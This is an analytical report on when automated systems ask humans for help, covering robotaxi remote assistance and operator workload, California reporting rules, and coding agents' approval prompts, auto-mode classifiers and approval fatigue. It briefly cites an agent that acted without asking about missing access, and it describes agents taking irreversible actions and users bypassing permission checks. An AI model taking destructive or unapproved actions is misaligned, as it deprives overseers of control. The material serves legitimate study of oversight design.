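Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with similar results. In a 2019 study by Neumeier and others, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. A delay of 300 milliseconds clearly impaired difficult manoeuvres but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones. In a 2022 study by Hoffmann and others, heavy video compression significantly lengthened reaction times. With milder compression, participants felt they were doing worse even though their reactions had not measurably slowed.

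In remote assistance, an extra 300 milliseconds of delay hardly matters when the operator takes 40 seconds to answer, provided the car checks the answer against the current scene. A blurred picture matters more because it may hide the detail the operator is asked about, such as whether a warning light is flashing. When the connection is poor, an agent asking for advice should therefore usually send a sharp picture slightly late rather than a blurred one immediately.

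### How many machines one person can serve

Researchers on human-robot teams use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long the machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. A robotaxi that drives for 29 minutes between requests and needs one minute of help has a fan-out of (29 + 1)/1, or 30.

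The true fan-out is usually lower. With 30 cars, the operator would have to work without a break, and each car would have to request help just as the operator finished with the previous one. If requests came at random, a car would wait nearly four minutes on average for its one-minute answer. Switching between cars also takes time. If the operator needs 15 seconds to get used to each new scene, the interaction time rises to 75 seconds and the fan-out falls to 24. The work may also continue after the answer. Experts consulted by Wolf and Diermeyer described a remote driver who hands control back to the car and then watches it until the two disconnect.

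Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated these losses for drones. When they included waiting in their simulation, the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67 per cent. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, where a drone waited because the operator had lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, such lapses reduced capacity by 36 per cent. The same reductions would cut the 30 robotaxis to 10 and 19, respectively. The loss should be smaller if each car sends an explicit request, because the operator doesn't have to notice that it is stuck.

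Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that the larger the share of time operators were occupied, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Adding a vehicle to a busy operator's list therefore slows the answers to all the others by more than the extra work alone would.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, also depends on how much the operator trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models, which don't make this distinction, both overestimated fan-out. If an operator insists on checking each robotaxi after 14 minutes on its own, and each check takes a minute, the fan-out is 15 however well the cars drive. A lack of trust would also explain some of the needless handovers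 in Coventry.

Some robot research gives higher figures. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. The robots were surveying an area, and an extra robot can help with that even if it sometimes stands idle, but an idle robotaxi may block a street. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. A person may be able to direct many robots in a swarm with a single command because the robots can share one goal, but each robotaxi has its own destination.

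### False alarms and misplaced reassurance

Research on alarms in aviation and medicine describes a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly to an alarm that is usually false, or ignore it. The effect probably takes a different form in remote assistance. A pilot or nurse has other work to do and can ignore an alarm, but answering requests is the remote operator's job, and a stopped car stays in the queue until somebody deals with it. The greater danger is that operators will approve requests without checking them properly. If 95 of every 100 requests end with "go ahead", an operator who approves all of them will be right 95 per cent of the time but wrong in all five cases that needed a different answer. Escalating too often would then also reduce the protection that asking provides.

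None of the experiments on remote operators described above varied the share of needless requests, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) studied drivers inside cars. They knew that the car might miss an obstacle or ask them to take over for no reason, and they rated their own awareness every 30 seconds. A similar experiment with remote operators could raise the share of needless requests step by step and count how many dangerous requests the operators approved.

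The nearest evidence comes from the monitoring experiment in Coventry. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a display that put a coloured border around each car's video. The border turned amber when the car had been stationary for ten seconds, which meant that it would probably move again. Near the end of each trial, the researchers left out this signal for one stopped car. Participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more cars that did.

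Bogg and Birrell attribute this to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, which the amber signal had restrained. A simpler possibility is that the participants reasonably concluded that something was broken. The border presumably stayed green, which meant "not stopped", while the video and a timer showed that the car had stopped. On either explanation, the amber signal prevented some needed interventions as well as needless ones.

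Participants also became more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 per cent of all needless interventions. Several participants said they couldn't tell whether such a stop was going as planned. A message such as "passenger still boarding" would probably have prevented many of these interventions.

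### When the agent suggests an answer

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and to do nothing when the machine raises no alarm. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it mainly in pilots and in doctors who use diagnostic software. Remote operators may be more vulnerable to it than either group. A doctor can examine the patient again, but a car's remote operator usually has only what the car's own sensors provide, so a dirty camera can cause both the car and the operator to make mistakes.

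In the Coventry experiment, the car's text message influenced participants more than anything else on the screen. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when the car asked for help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. Following the messages is sensible if they are right. Bogg and Birrell don't give separate figures for misleading messages, so we can't tell from their results how much of this agreement was bias.

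Suggestions make the operator's work easier. In *Introducing ROADS*, participants in some trials chose from up to three paths that the system offered, and in others placed waypoints or drew a path with the mouse. Average workload was 6.1 for choosing, 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. The cars also kept closer to the middle of the lane when participants chose a path, and drawing left the most requests unresolved. Part of the advantage of choosing was that it took fewer inputs. Getting through the roadworks took at least three inputs when choosing, seven with waypoints and ten when drawing. The experiment didn't test whether participants would reject a path that looked plausible but was dangerous.

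A calculation shows when a suggestion is worth the risk. Suppose the car's proposed answer is right 90 per cent of the time, and an operator who examines the scene independently is right 97 per cent. Over 100 requests, the independent operator prevents 7 errors. At the earlier costs of 200 per error and 10 per question, this saves 1,400 and costs 1,000, for a net gain of 400.

Suppose that showing the proposal halves the operator's time, so that 100 questions cost 500, but the operator accepts some proposals without checking them. Showing the proposal is still better as long as the operator fails to check in fewer than about 36 per cent of cases. If an error costs 10,000, the limit falls to 0.7 per cent. An agent can therefore safely suggest a way round a parked van, where a mistake means a short delay, but it should not suggest whether a junction is clear of people unless tests show that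 operators almost always check.

### What to put in a request

A good request states what the agent can't decide, why it has stopped and how long it has been waiting. Participants in Coventry valued the timer and the stated reason, but found too many messages distracting. More video doesn't always help. Mutzenich found that adding a rear-view picture to the front view reduced people's awareness of the scene. Yet in a trial described in *Introducing ROADS*, 15 people who supervised automated trucks asked for an all-round view. Both findings make sense if the extra view helps with some questions and distracts people on others. The request could first show the camera view of the problem and let the operator open the others with one click.

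If a mistake could hurt someone, the agent should ask the operator about a fact before revealing its own guess. An operator asked "What colour is the traffic light?" has to look at the light, but might approve "The light appears green. Proceed?" out of habit. Asking first also makes the answer a more independent check on the car's perception. For low-risk choices such as a detour, the agent should offer a short list of paths instead, to save time. The list should include "none of these", because an operator who dislikes every option may otherwise choose the least bad one.

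The operator also needs a way to answer "I cannot tell". The slides in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) include the question that a robotaxi in Austin asked before it wrongly passed a stopped school bus: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The question calls for a yes or a no, but an operator who can't see the signals clearly doesn't know which is true. The 22 scenes that Mutzenich discarded suggest that such cases are common, since even researchers who could watch the videos at leisure found the right answer debatable.

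If an unsure operator has a 60 per cent chance of guessing correctly and an error means a loss of 200, a guess loses 80 on average. Asking a colleague, moving the camera or keeping the car stopped is better if it loses less than that. For a harmless choice, guessing is often better. An answer of "I cannot tell" should therefore lead to a definite next step, such as a second opinion or the safe fallback. If the same question returns to the queue, operators will learn to guess.

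### What simulators leave out

The participants in these experiments were mostly unlike working operators. Their average age was 24 in *Introducing ROADS*, 26 in the study by Schrank and colleagues, and 27.5 in the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, and few had done similar work. Trained staff would probably handle the controls faster, but they might be worse at spotting a rare danger because they would have seen thousands of harmless requests, whereas the participants knew they were in an experiment and expected something to happen.

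Nobody could get hurt in a simulator, and the technical conditions were often easier than on the road. *Introducing ROADS* deliberately left out transmission delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used a constant delay, whereas the delay on a mobile connection can change from one second to the next. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), another simulator experiment on delay, judged its participants' performance good enough but concluded that remote operation still needs to be studied in real-world conditions.

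Comparisons between designs are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures. In a real control room, choosing a path will probably still be easier than drawing one, but the time per request may differ from the 40 to 58 seconds measured at one workstation with three rehearsed scenes.

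## Observation: how robotaxis and software agents ask for help in use

In the experiments on remote operators, researchers scripted the requests. In real use, the robotaxi or software agent decides when to ask, and the person who answers may already have seen thousands of similar requests. The best recent evidence comes from the seven companies' letters to Senator Markey and two Anthropic studies of its agents, all of which are companies' accounts of their own products.

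### What makes a vehicle ask

In the theory, an agent asks instead of acting, but a Waymo car can do both at once. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car may ask for more context "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The question then adds no travel time, and it takes no operator time if the car withdraws it before anyone opens it. Under those conditions, it is reasonable for the car to ask whenever its confidence is below a very high threshold.

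With this design, a count of requests would not show how often the cars had difficulty. Some requests only ask a person to check whether the cabin is empty or clean. Waymo therefore argues that the number is immaterial. The share of requests in which a person's answer changed the car's plan would be more useful, but Waymo kept that confidential too.

A May Mobility vehicle asks for help when it proposes something that may take it outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A member of staff then approves the proposal or suggests another. This rule doesn't depend on good confidence estimates, because the vehicle must ask before crossing the boundary regardless of its confidence. However, the rule doesn't protect against confident mistakes within the pre-approved behaviour, and asking staff to approve a ready-made plan invites automation bias.

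Motional's operators can approve the car's plan or replace it. For example, if traffic blocks a pick-up area, an operator may suggest two lane changes in a row to get round it instead of waiting. When nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it has stopped and Motional may send someone in person. The company also says that plans reviewed by operators can become training data, so that its cars need less help later. A mistake that operators make repeatedly could therefore affect the cars' later decisions as well as the trips the operators are helping with.

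Tesla's staff work through a queue of requests from cars and riders. Tesla's letter to Markey lists what they can do short of driving: give advice, change a waypoint, reboot a system, or nudge the car forwards or backwards. An operator may drive the car only when these have failed. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. This reduces the harm of stopping, a factor in the earlier theory, because a car that has stopped in a bad place need not stay there as long. Remote driving needs a working connection, so it can't replace a fallback that the car carries out alone.

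Aurora's trucks depend least on a reply from a remote human. Interiano describes a safety requirement that a truck should remain safe even if no one replies, whatever the reason. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say that their vehicles can reach a safe state on their own if the connection fails. These statements describe what the designs should do. A stop that is safe for the vehicle may still block other people.

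### Why vehicles per person says little

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. But the 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing, and the 3,000 include cars that are parked or charging. If the fleet covered its four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph, about 1,200 cars were moving at any moment, or 17 for each person on duty.

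Neither ratio shows how busy the staff are, because both leave out the request rate and the handling time. Suppose two companies each have 43 vehicles per operator, and each vehicle asks for help once every four hours. If answers take 20 seconds at one company and five minutes at the other, the first company's operators are busy for less than four minutes an hour and the second's for about 54. A company could also improve its ratio by changing the escalation threshold so that its cars ask less often, even in situations where they should ask.

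Waymo's figures set an upper limit on human help. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is 106 seconds per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. The true figure must be lower, because staff spend some time waiting for requests. If an answer takes about 50 seconds, as it did when people placed waypoints in the workstation experiment, staff could give at most two answers per ride. People therefore cannot be steering these cars for most of each trip, but the figures are consistent with either two answers per ride or one answer per hundred rides.

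Waymo also sends each request only to staff certified for that type, and only staff in the United States handle the most complex ones. Specialists probably answer more accurately, but dividing the staff makes waiting more likely. In the earlier queueing example, requests kept 50 of 70 operators busy on average, which left a margin of nearly three standard deviations. If those operators were split into two separate groups of 35, each with 25 busy on average, each group would have a margin of only two standard deviations.

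Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city and time of day, and if one centre fails, its system passes the work to another. Zoox, whose robotaxis get help from staff it calls tacticians, also controls demand. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy the tacticians are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Withdrawing cars from service shortens the queue without making any car more willing to proceed without help. This probably works well when the load builds up over an hour, but it can do little when a power cut has already stopped hundreds of cars with passengers inside.

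Operators' working hours vary between companies. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts. Those at Tesla spend about seven and a half hours at the desk, on at most five days in a row. Those at May Mobility do just under seven hours of active work, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. An operator's accuracy may fall towards the end of a long shift, so a company that measures it only in the first hour could set its escalation threshold too high.

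### How much the network delay matters

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the delays that companies reported in their letters and later correspondence. The table shows them in milliseconds, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, centres in the United States | 150 | – |
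| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The delays at Waymo's American and foreign centres differ by a tenth of a second, in an exchange that takes seconds, and the company doesn't use requests for remote assistance to avoid collisions. Senator Edward J. Markey's office therefore has a weak argument when it calls the spread in delays a serious risk for remote assistance because a dangerous situation can develop in tenths of a second. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and the 300 milliseconds it cites as dangerous come from research on remote driving.

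The concern about delay applies better to Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no delay figure. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the delay were 300 milliseconds each way, the car would travel 2.7 metres between a child stepping out and the operator's brake command arriving, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 2 mph, it would travel about half a metre. Tesla limits the risk by capping the speed, starting from a standstill and checking the connection first, and the car itself may brake.

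For the other companies, the longest delays matter more than the average delay. A half-second delay makes little difference to advice about a lane closure, but if the picture freezes for ten seconds, the operator may describe a scene that has since changed. Waymo tells its operators to escalate when delays become significant, and its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection.

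### Who may answer

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for remote staff on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* separates remote assistants from remote drivers much as J3016 does. Someone who only brakes a car remotely is a driver, while someone who tells the car to stop itself is an assistant. The January 2026 text of the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to vehicles in commercial service.

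| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Not needed | Needed |
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence held for the past three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs |
| Driving record | No specific standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certificate for each type of request | Certificate for each type of driving task |
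| Limits on hours | None | Heavy trucks only |

An earlier version of the rules required each assistant to hold a state permit, but the California DMV (2026) removed this requirement in its January draft. The lighter treatment makes sense if the vehicle reliably rejects bad advice. It is harder to justify when the vehicle can't settle a question itself, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, because a wrong answer from an assistant can then be as dangerous as a steering error.

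The rules set no maximum number of vehicles per assistant. Instead, a company must explain how it chooses the number of assistants to have available. This is a better requirement than a fixed ratio, since a ratio that is safe for one fleet could be unsafe for another. A company that wants to run cars without drivers must also tell the DMV what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay. The state can therefore obtain some of the information that companies withheld from Markey.

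California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but the section on remote assistants sets no limit for requests from the vehicles. The same staff may have to handle both in an emergency, so a company that plans only for its cars' requests could have too few people.

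The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so remote staff may work abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences. Markey's staff object that a foreign test doesn't show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local US rules and retrains them every six months. Neither side compares how accurately assistants in the Philippines and elsewhere answer the same requests, which would be the most useful evidence.

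German law instead requires the kind of engineering qualification that Schrank and colleagues' participants had. Neither that qualification nor a driving licence shows that a person can judge an unfamiliar scene on a screen within seconds, though an engineer may better understand why a sensor has mistaken a reflection for an obstacle, and a licensed driver should know who has priority at a junction. California's certificates for each type of request come closer to showing that a person can make such quick judgements, if the tests include hard cases.

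### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It divided the work into turns, each starting when the agent begins working and ending when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October and January, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is long enough for the user to have left the desk.

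Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is consistent with an agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. As Anthropic points out, some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and product features such as a planning mode may have prompted others.

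Software agents stop for different reasons than robotaxis do. In a sample of 500,000 turns, the most common reason, at 35 per cent of stops, was to let the user choose between approaches. Another 21 per cent were to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11 per cent to get approval before acting. A trained stranger could tell a robotaxi which lane is closed, but could not tell a software agent which of two designs the user would prefer. The PocketOS agent should have asked about its missing access.

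Users' interruptions give a rough idea of how often the agent should have asked for help but didn't. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, and new users 5 per cent. Across all users, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they stepped in with context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns. Asking would probably not have prevented some of the errors behind these interruptions, and users missed other errors, so the true rate of under-escalation could be lower or higher.

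Experienced users interrupted more often partly because they had stopped approving every step. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a change from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the agent may already have deleted a file by then.

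Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Under the theory, we would expect the opposite, since complex tasks leave more room for error. A likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

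Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked before every irreversible action and no others would therefore ask about once in 125 actions. The figure is uncertain because Claude itself classified the actions, looking at each in isolation, and could not always determine whether a deleted file had a backup or a trade was only a simulation. Even if the true share were three times as high, such an agent would ask far less often than one that needs approval for every step.

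### Approving without looking

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them, so they do object when a request gives them something worth judging.

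Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

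This is the closest evidence on the cry-wolf effect, which the experiments on remote operators didn't measure. It is an imperfect test because time and boredom increased along with the number of harmless prompts. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and developers may take more care with a live database. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, and even more people would probably have missed subtler ones.

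When reviewers are fatigued, they have to answer many more prompts for each mistake they prevent. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who never misses one answers 1,000 prompts to stop it. One who catches 13.6 per cent answers about 7,400, and one who catches 5 per cent answers 20,000. At that rate, a company that wants safety would do better to use the reviewers' time elsewhere.

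Too many questions can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Over-escalation can therefore cause under-escalation, although the basic theory treats them as opposite errors.

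Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate classifier to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend it to most of its other Claude apps.

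The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding a check by reviewers as inattentive as these would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the check still let through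 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that this review works better when the agent asks only about the few actions that could do lasting damage, because the reviewer then gives each request fresh attention. A reviewer who gets the same request as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon will probably just approve it.

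### Cars and code compared

Nuro's driverless vehicles can call trained staff, while its engineers leave coding agents running overnight in auto mode and review the results in the morning. The difference makes sense because delays affect them differently. A car waiting in a lane holds up its passengers and the traffic behind it, so an answer after ten minutes may be nearly useless. A waiting coding agent usually delays only its own task, but it may wait eight hours if its user is asleep.

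A longer wait for an answer should lower the confidence an agent needs to act without asking, but by much less when a mistake would be severe. Suppose that the user always answers correctly, and that the harm from asking is 10 during the day and 100 at night. If a mistake can be repaired and its harm is 200, the required confidence falls from 95 to 50 per cent, so at night the agent should usually go ahead. If the mistake would lose a database, with a harm of 1,000,000, the required confidence falls only from 99.999 to 99.99 per cent, so the agent should still wait until morning.

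Software mistakes are also easier to undo than collisions, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But a car can often reduce the danger by slowing down, and it gets new information as it approaches the problem. A deletion takes effect at once and may give no warning, so a software agent has to recognise the danger before it issues the command. A fixed list of actions that always need approval therefore suits software better than driving, where the same turn can be harmless or fatal depending on who is in the road.

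A robotaxi's remote operator is trained, certified and required to respond, but knows nothing about the situation until it appears on the screen. A coding agent's user knows what the work is for and what would be a disaster, but may be tired, absent or thinking about something else. A request to an operator should therefore show the scene, and a request to a user should explain the consequences, for example that a command will delete the live database and that no backup exists.

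A coding agent can also leave a question for its user and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It therefore loses much less time waiting than a car in a blocked lane, which has no other work to do.

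## Official records: what disengagement reports showed and what replaced them

For years, people compared self-driving cars using California's disengagement reports. The reports were a poor measure of safety. They were an even worse measure of how often driverless cars request remote help, because a car that receives remote advice stays in autonomous mode and so does not disengage.

### What companies had to report

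Under rules that took effect in April 2018, every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads sent the DMV a yearly report. The report listed the miles driven in autonomous mode and each disengagement, with the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who had switched the system off.

A switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. In a vehicle without a driver, it counted if someone had to deactivate the system to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A takeover therefore counted if the test driver grabbed the wheel because the car was drifting towards a cyclist, but not if the driver just wanted to park for lunch.

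Companies had to judge what safety "required". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that read the rule this way would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the written definition, even if their cars drove equally well.

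The reports contained both miles and disengagements, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement. This figure looked like a score, and the press ranked companies by it. Daw and colleagues also used it for their staffing estimates.

### Why the ranking misled

Test drivers take over based on their own judgement of risk, so the disengagement count depends on the driver's caution as well as the car's ability. Suppose two companies test identical software over 100,000 miles each, and in each fleet the software makes 20 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times, preventing all 20 crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and they take over 25 times, preventing 19. The first company averages 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second averages 4,000,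 although only the second has had a crash.

Driving on easy roads also raises a company's score. Suppose company A's cars disengage once every 12,000 miles on motorways and every 1,200 miles in cities, while company B's disengage once every 10,000 and every 1,000. A is better on both kinds of road. But if A does 90 per cent of its driving in cities and B does 90 per cent on motorways, A scores about 1,300 miles per disengagement and B about 5,300. The reports did name the type of road for each disengagement, but correcting the ranking would also require the number of miles driven on each type.

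The ranking also left out the most advanced cars, because companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles that ran under a deployment permit, which they need before they can charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo, then the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year. That is more than twice the test mileage of all companies, so the reports probably missed most of Waymo's driving.

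The DMV ended the reports in April 2026, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That is a fair criticism of the ranking, but the written descriptions were more useful. A regulator could have learned from them, for example, that one company's cars kept failing at roadworks.

The DMV had considered keeping the reports and making them stricter. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) contains the wording of an abandoned draft that would have required companies to report every month, classify the cause of each disengagement, and include disengagements even if a simulation predicted no crash would have followed. For driverless cars, the draft also covered cases where a remote person stepped in to drive or to bring the car to a safe stop. Even this draft would not have counted ordinary advice, such as which lane is closed.

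### The four new measures

Companies must now report system failures, vehicle immobilizations, hard braking and total miles travelled. The California DMV is phasing in parts of the new rules, so it will take time before anyone can compare companies on these measures.

Companies report a system failure when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated driving system from driving reliably. They and other interested parties had asked for this measure so that companies would no longer have to report routine takeovers. It removes the penalty for having cautious test drivers, but it may also leave out some of the most important cases. For example, if a car heads for wet concrete and the test driver grabs the wheel, no part has broken and the system has detected nothing wrong. The company has to decide whether this was a malfunction, and it has an interest in deciding that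 it wasn't. A driverless car cannot add to this count because it has no test driver to take over.

Hard braking means a car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Slowing from 40 to 33 mph in half a second would qualify. The company must report where the car braked, what kind of object it appeared to brake for, and how much speed it lost. According to the Assembly, 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause.

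Frequent hard braking may mean that a car recognises problems too late to slow down gently and ask for help. It may also mean that children often run into the road where the car drives, so this measure also depends partly on the route. The measure covers only test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis operate.

An immobilization is the measure closest to a request for help. It occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report immobilizations and mileage for deployed vehicles too, so the state will be able to calculate an immobilization rate for cars in commercial service.

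Each report must state how long the vehicle stood still, what people tried before they moved it, and whether it blocked emergency crews or stopped on railway tracks. It must also state whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at the same time, which could help the state distinguish a problem with one car from a failure across the fleet. Before these rules, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

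If a remote assistant answers the car's question and the car drives on, the stop does not count as an immobilization, however long the car has blocked the lane. The DMV will therefore learn about only some of the failed requests and none of the successful ones. It would not be able to tell whether ten immobilizations followed 20 requests or 20,000.

A company must file a report if a remote operator drives a stuck car to the kerb, but not if a remote assistant suggests a path there and the car follows it. This gives companies a reason to prefer advice to remote driving. It also gives them a reason to answer quickly and well, which helps the traffic behind the stopped car. But operators may feel some pressure to approve a doubtful plan rather than send someone out.

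### Stops that remote help resolves

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers, comes closer to recording requests for help. It acted after complaints from San Francisco, where emergency callers had reported robotaxis blocking traffic for minutes to hours. City agencies, including the public transport agency SFMTA, told the commission that existing reports left large gaps in what regulators and the public knew about driverless cars.

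The commission's staff first proposed that companies report every time a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company) wanted to report only the times when people had to retrieve a stopped car. The city suggested that a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls were harmless.

CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adopted a middle option, the stoppage event. A company must report one if the vehicle has stopped, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for at least two minutes. Outside assistance includes remote advice. Monthly fleet totals also include stoppages of at least 30 seconds, or of any length if someone has to attend in person. Waiting at a red light does not count by itself, but if the car then gets stuck, the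 time runs from when it first stopped.

The table applies both agencies' definitions to a driverless robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane and asks for help.

| How the stop ends | DMV immobilization | CPUC fleet totals | CPUC individual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives on without help after 3 minutes | No | No | No |
| It drives on with remote advice after 20 seconds | No | No | No |
| It drives on with remote advice after 90 seconds | No | Yes | No |
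| It drives on with remote advice after 3 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff arrive and drive it away after 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions can give very different counts for the same day. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events of two minutes or more, but fewer than 64 ended with someone retrieving the car, so at most that many would have counted as immobilizations.

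In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) objected that a stoppage event does not prove that the car needed help. Waymo argued that unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car could not have proceeded without assistance. This is reasonable. Suppose a car stops behind a delivery van, asks whether to go round it, and moves off when the answer arrives after 125 seconds. The van might have left five seconds later, and the car would then have continued by itself.

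For the first three months of 2025, the commission told companies to report all stops of two minutes or more, whether or not the car had needed help. This was to give them time to work out how to identify the stops where it had, which suggests that the distinction is difficult to make. The full definition applied from April 2025.

However, the objection concerns only the cause of each stop. A company can measure exactly how long a car stood still, whether it had asked for help and when an answer came, and these facts matter to the people stuck behind it. Experts could also get a good estimate of how many cars needed assistance by examining a random sample of stops instead of every one. The count can be too low as well as too high, because it leaves out requests that people answer within 30 seconds or while the car is still moving.

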